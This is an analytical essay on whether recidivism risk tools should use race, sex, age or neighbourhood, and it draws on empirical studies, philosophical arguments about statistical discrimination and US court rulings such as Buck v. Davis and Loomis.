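They illustrate it with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, some of whom will miss a court date. Eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the white defendants have a criminal history. Let H be 1 for those who do, and B be 1 for Black defendants. Fitting a regression with and without race gives

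with race: risk = 0.038 + 0.541H + 0.330B
without race: risk = 0.111 + 0.707H

Leaving race out raises the weight on criminal history from 54.1 to 70.7 points. Yang and Dobbie keep the lower weight and set B to 0.5 for everyone, which gives

risk = 0.203 + 0.541H

The constant adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change how defendants rank. Race affects the ranking only through the weights on the other inputs, and this effect matters when there are several other inputs. The court never needs to know a defendant's race. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* notes that Žliobaitė and Custers proposed a similar method in 2016.

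Yang and Dobbie also propose fitting the model on white defendants alone and applying it to everyone. The average predictions in their example are as follows.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race used to fit and to score | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% |
| Race used to fit, then held constant | 37% | 64% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 20% | 53% |

The predictions in the top row match the share of each group that misses court. Holding race constant reduces the gap from 35 points to 27 by moving both averages further from those shares. Yang and Dobbie's reason for using race is therefore nearly the opposite of the feature-bias argument. They consider every direct or indirect effect of race on the prediction unwarranted and try to remove it, whereas someone worried about feature bias wants the model to use race to interpret the record.

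Neither of their methods would correct the arrest example. If A is the white group and B the Black group, holding race constant would still give the same score to a member of A and a member of B who each have two arrests. Fitting the model on A alone would be worse for B, because it would apply A's weight of 20 points per arrest and give the B member a risk of 40% when the true risk is 20%.

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on pretrial data from New York City arraignments between 2008 and 2013. They found that nearly all commonly used algorithms included inputs correlated with race, which indirectly put Black defendants at a substantial disadvantage. Both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with those algorithms. This is good evidence that the choice of weights can affect who goes to jail, even though adding race made almost no difference to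 accuracy in Broward County. But fewer detentions do not show that the new scores estimate risk better, and in the worked example they estimate it worse.

### Results from federal and Wisconsin records

*Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020) compared three ways of reducing bias in the tool that federal probation officers use. The matched sample contained 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision, and the outcome was an arrest for a violent crime.

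The resulting algorithms ranked people by risk almost equally well. A randomly chosen person who had a violent arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't 71 to 72% of the time. But the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21, and the algorithms made different trade-offs between equal positive predictive value and equal false positive rates. So choosing between them mostly means deciding how to distribute errors. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that giving an algorithm access to race can maximise calibration and minimise imbalances in error rates, within the limits set by Chouldechova's formula.

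Results from Wisconsin are less favourable. In *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues built a data set of about 1.5 million criminal cases from the state's circuit courts between 2000 and 2018. They used sex, age, type of offence and criminal history to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years of judgment. Adding race increased the share of errors that disadvantaged Black defendants and improved accuracy marginally at most. Adding facts about the defendant's postcode area, such as income and education, reduced the racial differences in errors.

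They also fitted separate models for each racial group. The table shows their results for logistic regression.

| | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | Accuracy, white | Accuracy, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all, without race | 14.8% | 16.7% | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Separate model for each group | 12.8% | 25.3% | 65.3% | 63.6% |
| White defendants' model for both | 12.8% | 14.5% | 65.3% | 61.3% |

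With separate models for Black and white defendants, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grew from about 2 percentage points to over 12. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Black defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. The separate model for Black defendants also missed 49% of those who reoffended, down from 62%, so the mix of errors changed as well as the total.

The approach in the bottom row resembles Yang and Dobbie's proposal to fit a model on white defendants only. It nearly equalises the false positive rates, but it misses 67% of the Black defendants who reoffend. A county would have to decide whether flagging fewer people wrongly justifies missing that many.

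If feature bias were the main difference between the groups, and the outcome were sound, a separate model should have given Black defendants lower scores than the shared model did. In Wisconsin, it flagged more of them. Their recorded risk may really have been higher than the shared model estimated, or the outcome may have been as distorted as the inputs. The data do not show which explanation is correct. Ash and colleagues warn that adding race will not always increase unfairness, because its effect depends on how the data came about.

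Their result is compatible with Skeem and Lowenkamp's because the effect of including race depends on what the developer uses it for. A model fitted only to predict the record will use race in whatever way matches the record best, even if this widens a gap in error rates. A developer who wants to narrow that gap can use race to do so. Ash and colleagues themselves cite work showing that, when base rates differ, the best decisions under a fairness constraint require information about the protected attribute.

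### Separate tracks and separate cut-offs

Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, compare two ways of using race to reduce differences in error rates. One sets a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones. The other uses racial tracks, which weight the inputs differently for each group.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that tracks are easier to defend because they rely on a generalisation about evidence, such as what unstable housing indicates for people of a given race, rather than about the race itself. She compares this to police using a witness's description of a suspect. She also thinks race affects the defendant only indirectly, because it determines which other facts the tool considers.

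Purves and Davis reply with an example of two defendants who differ only in race. Each has two convictions for drug possession. The white track adds two points per conviction, and the Black track adds one, to allow for heavier drug policing of Black Americans. Each defendant's other answers add six points, and ten counts as high risk. The white defendant scores ten and the Black defendant eight, so only the white defendant is rated high risk, and only because of race. To infer a defendant's risk from unstable housing, the tool must also assume that members of that race with unstable housing reoffend at a certain rate, which is a generalisation about members of a race. The reply seems right. A developer could also apply the racial adjustment at the end of the calculation and get the same scores, and it is hard to see why the order should matter morally.

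Purves and Davis give a different reason to prefer tracks to separate cut-offs. With separate cut-offs, every white defendant would prefer the one for Black defendants. Tracks need not have this effect. If unstable housing adds points only for white defendants and low education only for Black defendants, some people in each group would do better on the other track. More accurate tracks might also lower the false positive rate in both groups, which would give members of both a reason to accept them.

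This defence covers fewer cases than it seems to. In its own drug example, everyone with a drug conviction would score lower on the Black track, and no white defendant would score higher. Such tracks disadvantage white defendants in the same way as separate cut-offs, and a developer correcting for heavier policing would create this kind of track by lowering the weight on arrests. Tracks avoid the problem only if other differences between them push scores the other way. Supporters also hoped that both groups would have fewer false positives, but in Wisconsin the false positive rate fell for white defendants and rose for Black defendants.

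Purves and Davis leave open whether separate cut-offs are permissible. Raising only the Black cut-off would not make white defendants worse off, because low-risk labels are not scarce, unlike jobs or university places. This is a fair reply to the comparison with affirmative action, but it leaves out the people a wrongly released defendant might harm, many of whom would be Black.

### Removing race from medical equations

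In medicine, by contrast, a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF.

One example is the equation doctors use to estimate kidney function. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that until 2021 the equation inflated Black patients' results by about 16 to 21%. This could make their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delay a transplant. The national transplant network required programmes to submit corrections for Black patients already on the waiting list.

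McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly. Research described in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* found that changing the equation is probably not enough to achieve health equity, because many structural inequities remain.

Leaving out race helped Black patients get kidney transplants, but in the diabetes example it led doctors to miss patients who needed screening. The effect depends on whether the race term raises or lowers the estimate and whether a higher estimate helps or harms the patient. Better access to transplants doesn't by itself show that the new kidney estimates are more accurate, since the old delays could justify a correction for reasons other than accuracy.

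### Whether people would accept group-aware models

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether Americans object to group-aware tools on principle or because they expect harm. In July 2020 they asked 1,009 people, representative of the country by sex, age and ethnicity, about tools for pretrial release. Half considered tools that use race, and the other half tools that use gender. Among those who received no further information, 90% preferred a race-blind tool to a race-specific one, and 76% strongly preferred it. A smaller majority, 65%, preferred a gender-blind tool.

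Other participants first read a passage reporting experts' view that blindness could lead to worse outcomes for Black or female defendants. The passage on race used the feature-bias argument that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three arrests indicate less risk for a Black man than for a white man. Average support then rose to about zero for both race and gender, on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the group-specific one). The shift was similar in follow-up studies of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

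A third set of participants saw figures from a hypothetical study in which the blind tool released half of each group, while the group-specific tool released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants. Support for the group-specific tool rose with the share of these defendants it released. People who were told that a race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants answered much like those who were told nothing about release rates, which suggests that most people already assume it would.

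These results suggest that many people oppose the use of race because of the effects they expect. But an average near zero means that people were divided or undecided, not that they approved. The passage was also one-sided. It omitted distorted outcomes and data like Wisconsin's, where using race increased the errors against Black defendants. When participants had to choose between two reasons for leaving out race or gender, most chose the view that it is wrong to categorise people this way, although even this group became more willing to accept a race-specific tool after reading the passage.

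Nyarko and colleagues suggest that officials fit a group-blind model and a group-aware model to past data and use the group-aware one only if it benefits the protected group, though they note that it is unclear whether this is legal. By that test, Wisconsin would probably keep the blind model if its aim was to avoid wrongly flagging Black defendants. The test would be harder to apply to PATTERN, because adding race would probably lower Black prisoners' scores for general recidivism and raise their scores for violence.

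## Whether an accurate group rate justifies treating a person by it

A common objection in Nyarko and colleagues' survey is that it is wrong to categorise people by race at all, and better data would not answer it. To isolate that objection, suppose a county has a perfect record of who commits crimes. Among defendants with the same criminal history, 36% of group A and 28% of group B commit a new offence within two years. The groups are the same size, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 35%. A group-blind model gives all these defendants a risk of 32%, so the court releases them, whereas a group-aware model leads it to detain all those in group A.

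Of every 100 people the court then detains, 36 would have committed an offence and 64 would not. The court would have released each of those 64 if he had belonged to group B.

### The case for using the rate

Two well-known defences of statistical discrimination of this kind are a 2003 book on profiling by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and a 2004 article by Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser. Combined and applied to the county, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

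1. Among people with the same record, members of A reoffend more often than members of B.
2. Membership of A is therefore evidence that a person will reoffend.
3. All evidence about what someone will do relies on generalisations from other people, so this evidence is no different in kind from a criminal record.
4. A court that uses it can prevent more crime for the same number of detentions.
5. The harm to people whom the court detains by mistake does not outweigh that benefit or violate their rights.
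6. The court may therefore use it.

Schauer argues that all evidence relies on generalisations. A witness's statement, for example, is useful only because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. Risse and Zeckhauser argue that much of the hurt people feel when police profile them comes from racism elsewhere in society, and would remain if the profiling stopped. Their argument is more plausible for a brief roadside stop than for detention, which can cause people to lose their jobs whatever they think it implies about them.

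The defenders can also ask their critics to explain how using race differs from using convictions, which few of those critics oppose. Suppose that members of B with one more conviction also have a risk of 36%. The court detains them too, and again 64 in every 100 would have committed no offence.

### Evidence about a person and evidence about an act

Some critics deny that a group's rate is evidence about what a particular member has done. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) defend a version of this view for criminal trials, although they accept Schauer's point about generalisations. They discuss a 1994 American case in which two brothers of Hmong ancestry faced drug charges in Minneapolis. In law enforcement data, 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of its population, so a smuggler was about 15 times as likely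 as a random resident to be Hmong. If a package of drugs sent to the brothers' address made their guilt 50% likely, multiplying the odds by 15 would raise that probability above 90%.

Di Bello and colleagues reject this calculation because the 95% describes smuggling in general. The mix of people who commit a type of crime varies with place, time and method, so nobody knows how likely it was that whoever committed this crime was Hmong. They compare the figure to testimony from an eyewitness when nobody knows how far away she stood or how good the light was. A statistician could reply that the average is still the best guess available, even if it is unstable.

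Either way, this objection doesn't apply to risk tools. A tool predicts whether someone will commit any new offence, and Di Bello and colleagues accept that a profile can be strong evidence of that. They suspect that this partly explains why people object less to profiles in pretrial decisions than at trial. In the invented county, group membership is therefore evidence about the defendants, so the objection to using it has to be moral.

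### Treating a person as an individual

Many people would say that the court violates a right to individual treatment. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, shows how hard it is to specify what this right requires. If it requires a decision tailored to the person, a group-aware model satisfies it better than a group-blind one, because it uses one more fact about them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen points out that a more tailored decision can also leave someone worse off, and that tailoring conflicts to some extent with applying general laws equally. He doubts that such a right can rule out statistical discrimination. If the right forbids all inference from other people's behaviour, no prediction can satisfy it, including one based on a criminal record.

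Other accounts focus on respect for a person's choices. Antony Duff argues that the state must presume citizens harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. This presumption explains why police should not treat a man as a suspect because of his race. But as Jorgensen notes, it does not protect people who have already been convicted, and many risk tools are used on such people.

Benjamin Eidelson's account requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped his own life, and not to treat him as incapable of choosing differently. A court that looked only at race would clearly fail the first requirement. It is less clear whether a court would fail it by weighing the whole criminal record and then adding race. A judge who took the 36% rate as showing what members of A are like by nature would fail the second requirement and also make an attribution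 error. But a judge can use the rate as a forecast without believing that.

### Predictors that people can foresee and avoid

Jorgensen interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. Wrongdoing by some people does not weaken anyone else's claim against extra costs, even if they belong to the same group. She therefore sets three conditions for using a fact as a predictor in criminal law:

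- People must be able to control it.
- They must be able to know that officials use it, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it.
- Any extra burden that people cannot avoid must bring greater benefits to those same people.

An additional conviction differs from membership in A because the members of B who have one could have avoided it, at least if the conviction was sound, whereas the members of A could not have avoided belonging to A.

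Jorgensen's test excludes not only race but also age, gender, neighbourhood, income, education, earlier contact with the police, and friends' arrest records. Of the five inputs to the COMPAS violence scale, only history of violence and history of noncompliance seem likely to pass. Northpointe's secrecy about its calculations is a separate problem. Removing the excluded inputs would probably reduce accuracy. Jorgensen reports that a predictor using only date of birth and number of past convictions did at least as well as COMPAS, and her test would remove date of birth. She accepts that a tool that passed might predict too poorly to be worth using.

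Officials may worry that people will manipulate predictors they know about. Jorgensen replies that this is harmful only if someone can easily change the predictor without changing the underlying risk. Students who practise reasoning to improve their scores on the law school admission test also become better candidates. Similarly, knowing that large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser attract police attention may deter some people from a step towards making a bomb.

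It is harder to say why control should matter so much when the aim is prevention. States quarantine people who could not have avoided an infection, and can even quarantine people who have only been exposed to a disease and may be healthy. But quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, and a test or the passage of time soon shows who is ill. Someone in jail awaiting trial cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. The comparison supports short restrictions on people who have done nothing to deserve them better than it supports months in jail.

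Jorgensen also questions using scores only to help people, for instance by waiving bail for those at low risk. The benefits would go to people without the markers of disadvantage that raise scores. Once only marginalised groups faced detention, fewer voters would care about ending it, so she thinks a partial reform may be worse than none. But it is a lot to ask defendants whom the partial reform would release to stay in jail for the sake of a larger reform that might never come.

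She is more hopeful about financial crime, which she considers easier to predict and which tends to have more victims per offence. Extra scrutiny is also only a nuisance for most of the well-off people it would affect.

### Adding to an earlier injustice

Deborah Hellman's account starts from how the group difference arose. She argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice, meaning they should avoid using the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to make its victim worse off. One of her examples is an insurer that charges women more if their partners have abused them. The women may be more likely to need medical care, but the higher premium adds to the harm the abuser did them. The American life insurers that charged Black customers more did something similar.

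Suppose the eight-point gap between A and B exists because employers refuse to hire members of A. The court would then be jailing people partly because of what employers did to their group. The rate's accuracy does not justify this, because an accurate rate includes the effects of the employers' discrimination and so carries them into the court's decision.

A court has to weigh the duty against other reasons, including the safety of future victims. The duty also applies to more than race. If a boy's school failed him and he turned to theft, his convictions are partly an effect of that injustice, and a court that lengthens his detention because of them may compound it. The critics' distinction between race and convictions is therefore one of degree.

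The duty also does not count against every use of race. A group-aware model that corrects for heavier drug policing of one group stops the court from adding to the harm. Applying the duty requires knowing what caused the difference between the groups, so Emerick and Hildebrand's demand for an explanation is easier to defend here than as a general rule for forecasting.

### How much evidence a harmful decision needs

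In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose that 95% of the Black people in the club that evening worked there. Guessing that Franklin did too would then have been reasonable, but she still seems to have made a mistake that better statistics would not excuse.

One explanation is that the woman treated the question of whether Franklin was an attendant as settled when a mistake would do too much harm. Jorgensen suggests that it is reckless to harm someone intentionally unless one's confidence is high and resilient, meaning that further information is unlikely to reduce it. The more harmful the act, the more resilient the confidence must be. Confidence based only on a group rate is rarely resilient. The club's attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so a glance at his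 clothes should have changed the woman's mind. The philosopher Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief about someone can itself wrong them.

Mistakes based on race also tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. Each stranger may think the risk of a mistake is small, but only the person being judged bears the combined risk. If that person faces a 5% chance of such a mistake in each of 20 separate encounters, the chance of at least one is 64%.

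This explains the insult at the club better than it explains what is wrong in court. The woman acted as though Franklin certainly worked there. A court can detain someone at a 36% risk without believing that he will offend, and it should believe that he probably won't. The demand for resilience does apply to the decision to detain him, but it applies equally to the man from B with the extra conviction, since a job offer or an interview could change either estimate. The demand is a good reason to find out more before detaining anyone, but a weaker reason to single out race.

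### Skin colour and height

In 2018, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper that mentioned racial bias in predictions of reoffending in one sentence. A commenter called Larks objected that the unequal false positive rates ProPublica reported followed from unequal base rates. Piper agreed to look for a better source, but added that most people do not want a system that treats two otherwise identical people differently by race.

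Another commenter was 80% confident that there was "no big problem with using skin color" in criminal justice algorithms, since courts would obviously use height. If the culprit must have been at least two metres tall, height is clearly relevant when one suspect is 2.10 metres and another is 1.60. Someone replied, correctly, that the algorithm was for estimating future crime. Di Bello and colleagues draw a distinction that shows why this matters. Height counts against the taller suspect because of a known fact about that particular crime, and a forecast of reoffending contains no such fact.

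The same commenter argued that nobody can consistently ignore skin colour, because it is correlated with traits a court should consider, such as strength and impulsivity. This does not follow, because a court can use a direct measure of impulsivity and decline to guess at it from race, although this loses some accuracy. Ignoring race is still difficult in practice, since a group-blind model can recover some of the effect of race from its other inputs.

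Piper compared the exclusion of race to other rules that she thought sacrificed predictive power, such as the requirement for a warrant. The commenter replied that such rules have practical purposes. Warrants limit the number of costly searches, for instance, and defence lawyers make verdicts more accurate in the long run. Piper then said that she did not consider fairness a fundamental part of morality either, but thought it especially useful in a justice system. Her practical reasons included these:

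- Some religious beliefs probably predict less reoffending, but treating all religions alike keeps people from fighting over them, and the same may be true of race.
- Small differences can grow when officials act on them at several stages. If a group is 10% more likely to fare badly at each of five stages in a row, it is 61% more likely to fare badly at all five.
- People who distrust the courts are less willing to report crimes, testify or serve honestly on juries.

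(The figures in the second point are an illustration. Piper's own example was a career with many promotions.) The point about trust is persuasive, but it depends on what the public thinks. In the survey by Nyarko and colleagues, opposition to race-specific tools weakened considerably after people read an argument for them.

Another commenter argued that if society may jail people partly for their skin colour, those with the wrong colour gain less by obeying the law. Suppose a county jails 60% of offenders and 5% of other people, so offending raises the chance of jail by 55 percentage points. If the county starts jailing 15% of one group's law-abiding members, offending raises the chance for people in that group by only 45 points. They then have less reason to obey the law, much as the distrusted workers in Coate and Loury's model had less reason to train. But if the policy also raises the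 rate for the group's offenders from 60% to 70%, the difference is still 55 points and the incentive is unchanged. The argument therefore works only if the policy raises the chance of jail more for the group's innocent members than for its offenders.

### Race, age and neighbourhood

The objections are easiest to tell apart when applied to two defendants who differ in only one recorded attribute. Their risks are again 36% and 28%, and the cut-off is 35%.

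If a court detains one man and releases another who differs only in race, because the first man's racial group has a higher recidivism rate, nearly every objection to treating people by group rates applies. The detained man can't change his race, the difference in rates may well come from earlier injustice, and he probably faces similar suspicion elsewhere. People who learn that the other man was released may also trust the court less.

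Now suppose that the first man is 22 and the second is 40. The first can't control his age either, so Jorgensen's test excludes it as a factor. Yet her standard of fair shares seems to allow more use of age than she does. Everyone who reaches 40 was once 22, so a rule that burdens the young burdens most people for part of their lives, unlike a racial rule. This is only a partial defence, because a man jailed at 22 may never appear in court at 40 to receive the benefit. Hellman's duty gives little reason to object to using age, since the higher risk at 22 is not usually the result of a wrong.

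If the men differ only in neighbourhood, the first could in theory move. Jorgensen thinks moving is not a real choice for most people in poor areas. Where segregation created those areas, Hellman's duty applies too. Neighbourhood may also stand in for race. But it describes a person's situation, which a court can sometimes change. If the higher risk comes from a lack of jobs or treatment nearby, the same 36% is a better argument for releasing the man with help to find them elsewhere than for jailing him.

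The case against using the group rate is strongest for race, weaker for neighbourhood, and weakest for age. Anyone who thinks that only accuracy matters, or that only control matters, must treat all three alike.

### Which group's rate

These examples assumed that each person had one risk, which a good enough record would reveal. In practice, everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

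Figures from Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, show how much the choice can matter. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,542 releases from the region's prisons between 2010 and 2019. The outcome was whether the person returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime.

| Group | Share who returned to prison |
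|---|---|
| Aged 30 or over | 36% |
| Under 30 | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| Men | 38% |
| Spanish nationals | 37% |
| Foreigners | 42% |

A 40-year-old Spanish woman belongs to groups with recidivism rates of 36% by age, 47% by sex and 37% by nationality. All three figures are accurate, but a court with a cut-off of 40% would detain her based on her sex and release her based on her age or nationality. The difference between women and men also varies by place. In Broward County, women were less likely than comparable men to be arrested again, while in Catalonia a larger share of women than of men returned to prison, though the Catalan figures do not adjust for other differences.

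A narrower group resembles the person more closely, but its rate is less certain because it contains fewer people. Using everything in the file would mean taking the rate among people who match her in all respects, and there may be no such people. Just 20 yes-or-no questions produce more than a million possible sets of answers, far more than the number of releases in the Catalan data. If 25 people do match, and 40% of them returned to prison, the standard error of that rate is about 10 percentage points.

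Statistical models get round this by assuming, for example, that each past conviction adds the same number of points for everyone. Those assumptions determine whose history counts towards her score, and how much. Two developers can choose different assumptions and build models that are equally accurate on average but give her different scores.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens. Catalan prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo used its 43 inputs to build simple scoring systems with whole-number weights. They collected 78 models whose error rates on past cases were within one percentage point of the best they had found, and whose errors were spread similarly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Any of the 78 would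 have been a plausible choice. They then applied the models to 1,881 people released in 2019.

All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. For the rest, two models chosen at random disagreed about 30% of the time. Across the whole group, two random models agreed about a random person 91% of the time, even though their weights for the same inputs varied considerably. Most of the disagreements were about people near the cut-off.

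This is more agreement than earlier studies found, including studies of COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo think their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and none could lower a person's score for an unfavourable fact. But the models must often have been wrong together, because models of this kind were right only about 65% of the time on the 2019 releases. Adding more models to the collection could only reduce the share of people on whom all of them agree.

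An accurate group rate is a much weaker justification for treating someone as high-risk when they are near the cut-off. An official can't say that the evidence required a high-risk rating if an equally good model would have given a low one. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, based on the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. They argue that this spares prisoners from having to challenge a formula they cannot see.

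On the 2019 releases, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43% for a typical single model fitted for accuracy alone. It missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17% for the single model. That is about 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and about 75 more missed. Part of the success may be specific to the data, because the training file included people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already returned to prison but left out those who had not, since their five years were not yet over.

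Under the rule, developers must also justify how many models they include and how accurate each must be, because those choices will determine some people's ratings. Each added model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a large enough collection might rate almost everyone near the cut-off as low risk.

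## Why the law treats race differently from sex and age

The moral case against acting on a group rate is stronger for race than for age, and American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Officials largely agree that recidivism risk tools should exclude race, but many tools use age and some use sex. Courts have stated this distinction more clearly than they have explained the reasons for it.

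### Three levels of scrutiny

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. A state may still treat groups differently if it can justify doing so, but it needs a stronger justification for some groups than for others. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three standards that courts apply.

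| Standard | Main examples | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin | The rule is the least restrictive means to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex | The rule is substantially related to an important interest |
| Rational basis | Age, disability | The rule has a rational connection to a legitimate interest |

A state that put race into a risk model could probably show that preventing crime is a compelling interest. It would also have to show that no tool without race would serve that interest about as well. In Broward County, adding race to a model barely changed its accuracy, so the state would struggle to meet this second requirement.

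The evidence for including sex is better, since tools that ignore it tend to overstate women's risk, but a real difference between men and women may not be enough to make its use legal. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court thought sex was a poor guide to who would drive drunk, since 98% of the young men had no such arrest. A state could reply that a risk tool combines sex with many other facts, whereas the beer law relied on sex and age alone.

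Age is much easier to defend. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, and a rational connection is all that the state needs.

These standards apply when a tool takes group membership as an input. A group-blind tool with unequal error rates is harder to challenge. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law is not unconstitutional just because it affects one race more than another. The challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose, so ProPublica's figures alone would not be enough to strike down the use of COMPAS.

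### Race as evidence of danger

Texas juries can impose a death sentence only if they find unanimously, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the defendant is likely to commit violence in the future. The sentence therefore depends partly on predicting risk. After a jury convicted Duane Buck of murder, his own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck was unlikely to be dangerous. But Quijano's report also listed Buck's race as a factor that increased the probability of violence, according to a case summary by the UNC School of Government (2017). The lawyer knew this and asked him about it in front of the jury, which sentenced Buck to death.

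Quijano had testified in other cases too. Justia's summary, *Buck v. Davis* (2017), recounts that the Supreme Court threw out a death sentence in a case where Quijano had counted Hispanic heritage against the defendant. The Texas attorney general then identified six cases in which Quijano had testified. The state agreed to new sentencing hearings in five but fought Buck's request.

The Supreme Court ruled for Buck in 2017. It held that no competent lawyer would have introduced this evidence, and that there was a reasonable probability Buck would have received a different sentence without it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses", rejecting the lower courts' view that the references to race were too brief to matter.

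The ruling concerned the right to a competent lawyer, so it did not directly decide whether a state may use race in a risk tool. But the Court added that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is likely to be dangerous because of his race. The Court did not make this depend on whether Quijano's statistics were accurate. The same objection would very likely apply to a state's use of a risk tool that predicts dangerousness from race.

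Roberts also gave a general reason, quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Grants Relief to Duane Buck* (2025). He wrote that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are", and that punishing someone for an immutable characteristic contradicts that principle. Taken literally, this would also rule out age and sex, since a defendant controls neither. At Buck's trial, the prosecutor asked Quijano about both sex and race as factors that made Buck more dangerous, but the Supreme Court objected only to race. That result fits better with the Court's other reason, which was that the testimony appealed to an old stereotype of Black men as prone to violence, and did so on the very question the jury had to decide.

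### Sex and accuracy in Wisconsin

A year earlier, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had accepted a risk tool that takes account of sex. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The tool, COMPAS, rated him high risk on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing that rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

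Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check its secret formula, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that a tool that ignored the difference between men and women would misclassify both, so including sex benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex when choosing the sentence.

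Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* but did not claim an equal protection violation, so the court never applied intermediate scrutiny. The ruling is therefore narrow, and another defendant could still make that claim.

The court's argument about accuracy also depends on how COMPAS uses sex, which the two sides disputed. Loomis thought the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The State said it scored everyone the same way and then ranked each person against a norm group of their own sex. Suppose a raw score is higher than those of 70% of women but only 50% of men. Under the State's version, a woman with that score would be in the eighth of ten levels (high risk) and a man in the sixth (medium). If men with that raw score reoffend more often than women with it, the woman would be labeled higher risk than the man despite being less likely to reoffend. The accuracy argument therefore supports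 the version Loomis suspected better than the State's, although the State's version would probably have benefited him as a man.

The court limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. They must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, that some studies have raised questions about how it treats minority offenders, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

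These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider a high score when deciding against probation but may not use it to decide whether to send the defendant to prison, and for many defendants those are the same decision. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but an appeals court can rarely test such a statement.

### What other rules and ordinary people say

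Other American rules vary in how they treat sex and age. Nguyen and colleagues searched case law, statutes and regulations and found a clear consensus only on leaving out race and national origin. Regulations in Pennsylvania and California list both sex and age as risk factors, while comparable regulations in Illinois and Oregon list neither. A New Jersey statute forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. New York requires assessments of sex offenders to consider their age at first offence.

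The review probably overstates some of the conflict. It treats a federal court's order in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021) as an implicit stance against using age, but the court had not yet decided that question. It only let an expert inspect COMPAS data so that people who had committed crimes as juveniles could try to show that the tool penalised them for their youth.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on which facts should count when deciding whether two defendants are alike. This matters for individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar outcomes. If race counts as a difference, it is easier to excuse rating a Black defendant and a white defendant differently when they have the same record.

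The experiment used 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal records. In each pair, a model had rated one person low risk and the other high risk for a violent arrest. The 234 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, judged whether the different ratings were fair. Some saw only the criminal records, and others also saw each defendant's race, sex or age. If seeing one of these facts made people more willing to accept the different ratings, that would be a reason to ignore the fact when comparing defendants.

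| Information shown | Judgements that the different ratings were fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Criminal record and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal record and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal record and age | 58.5% |

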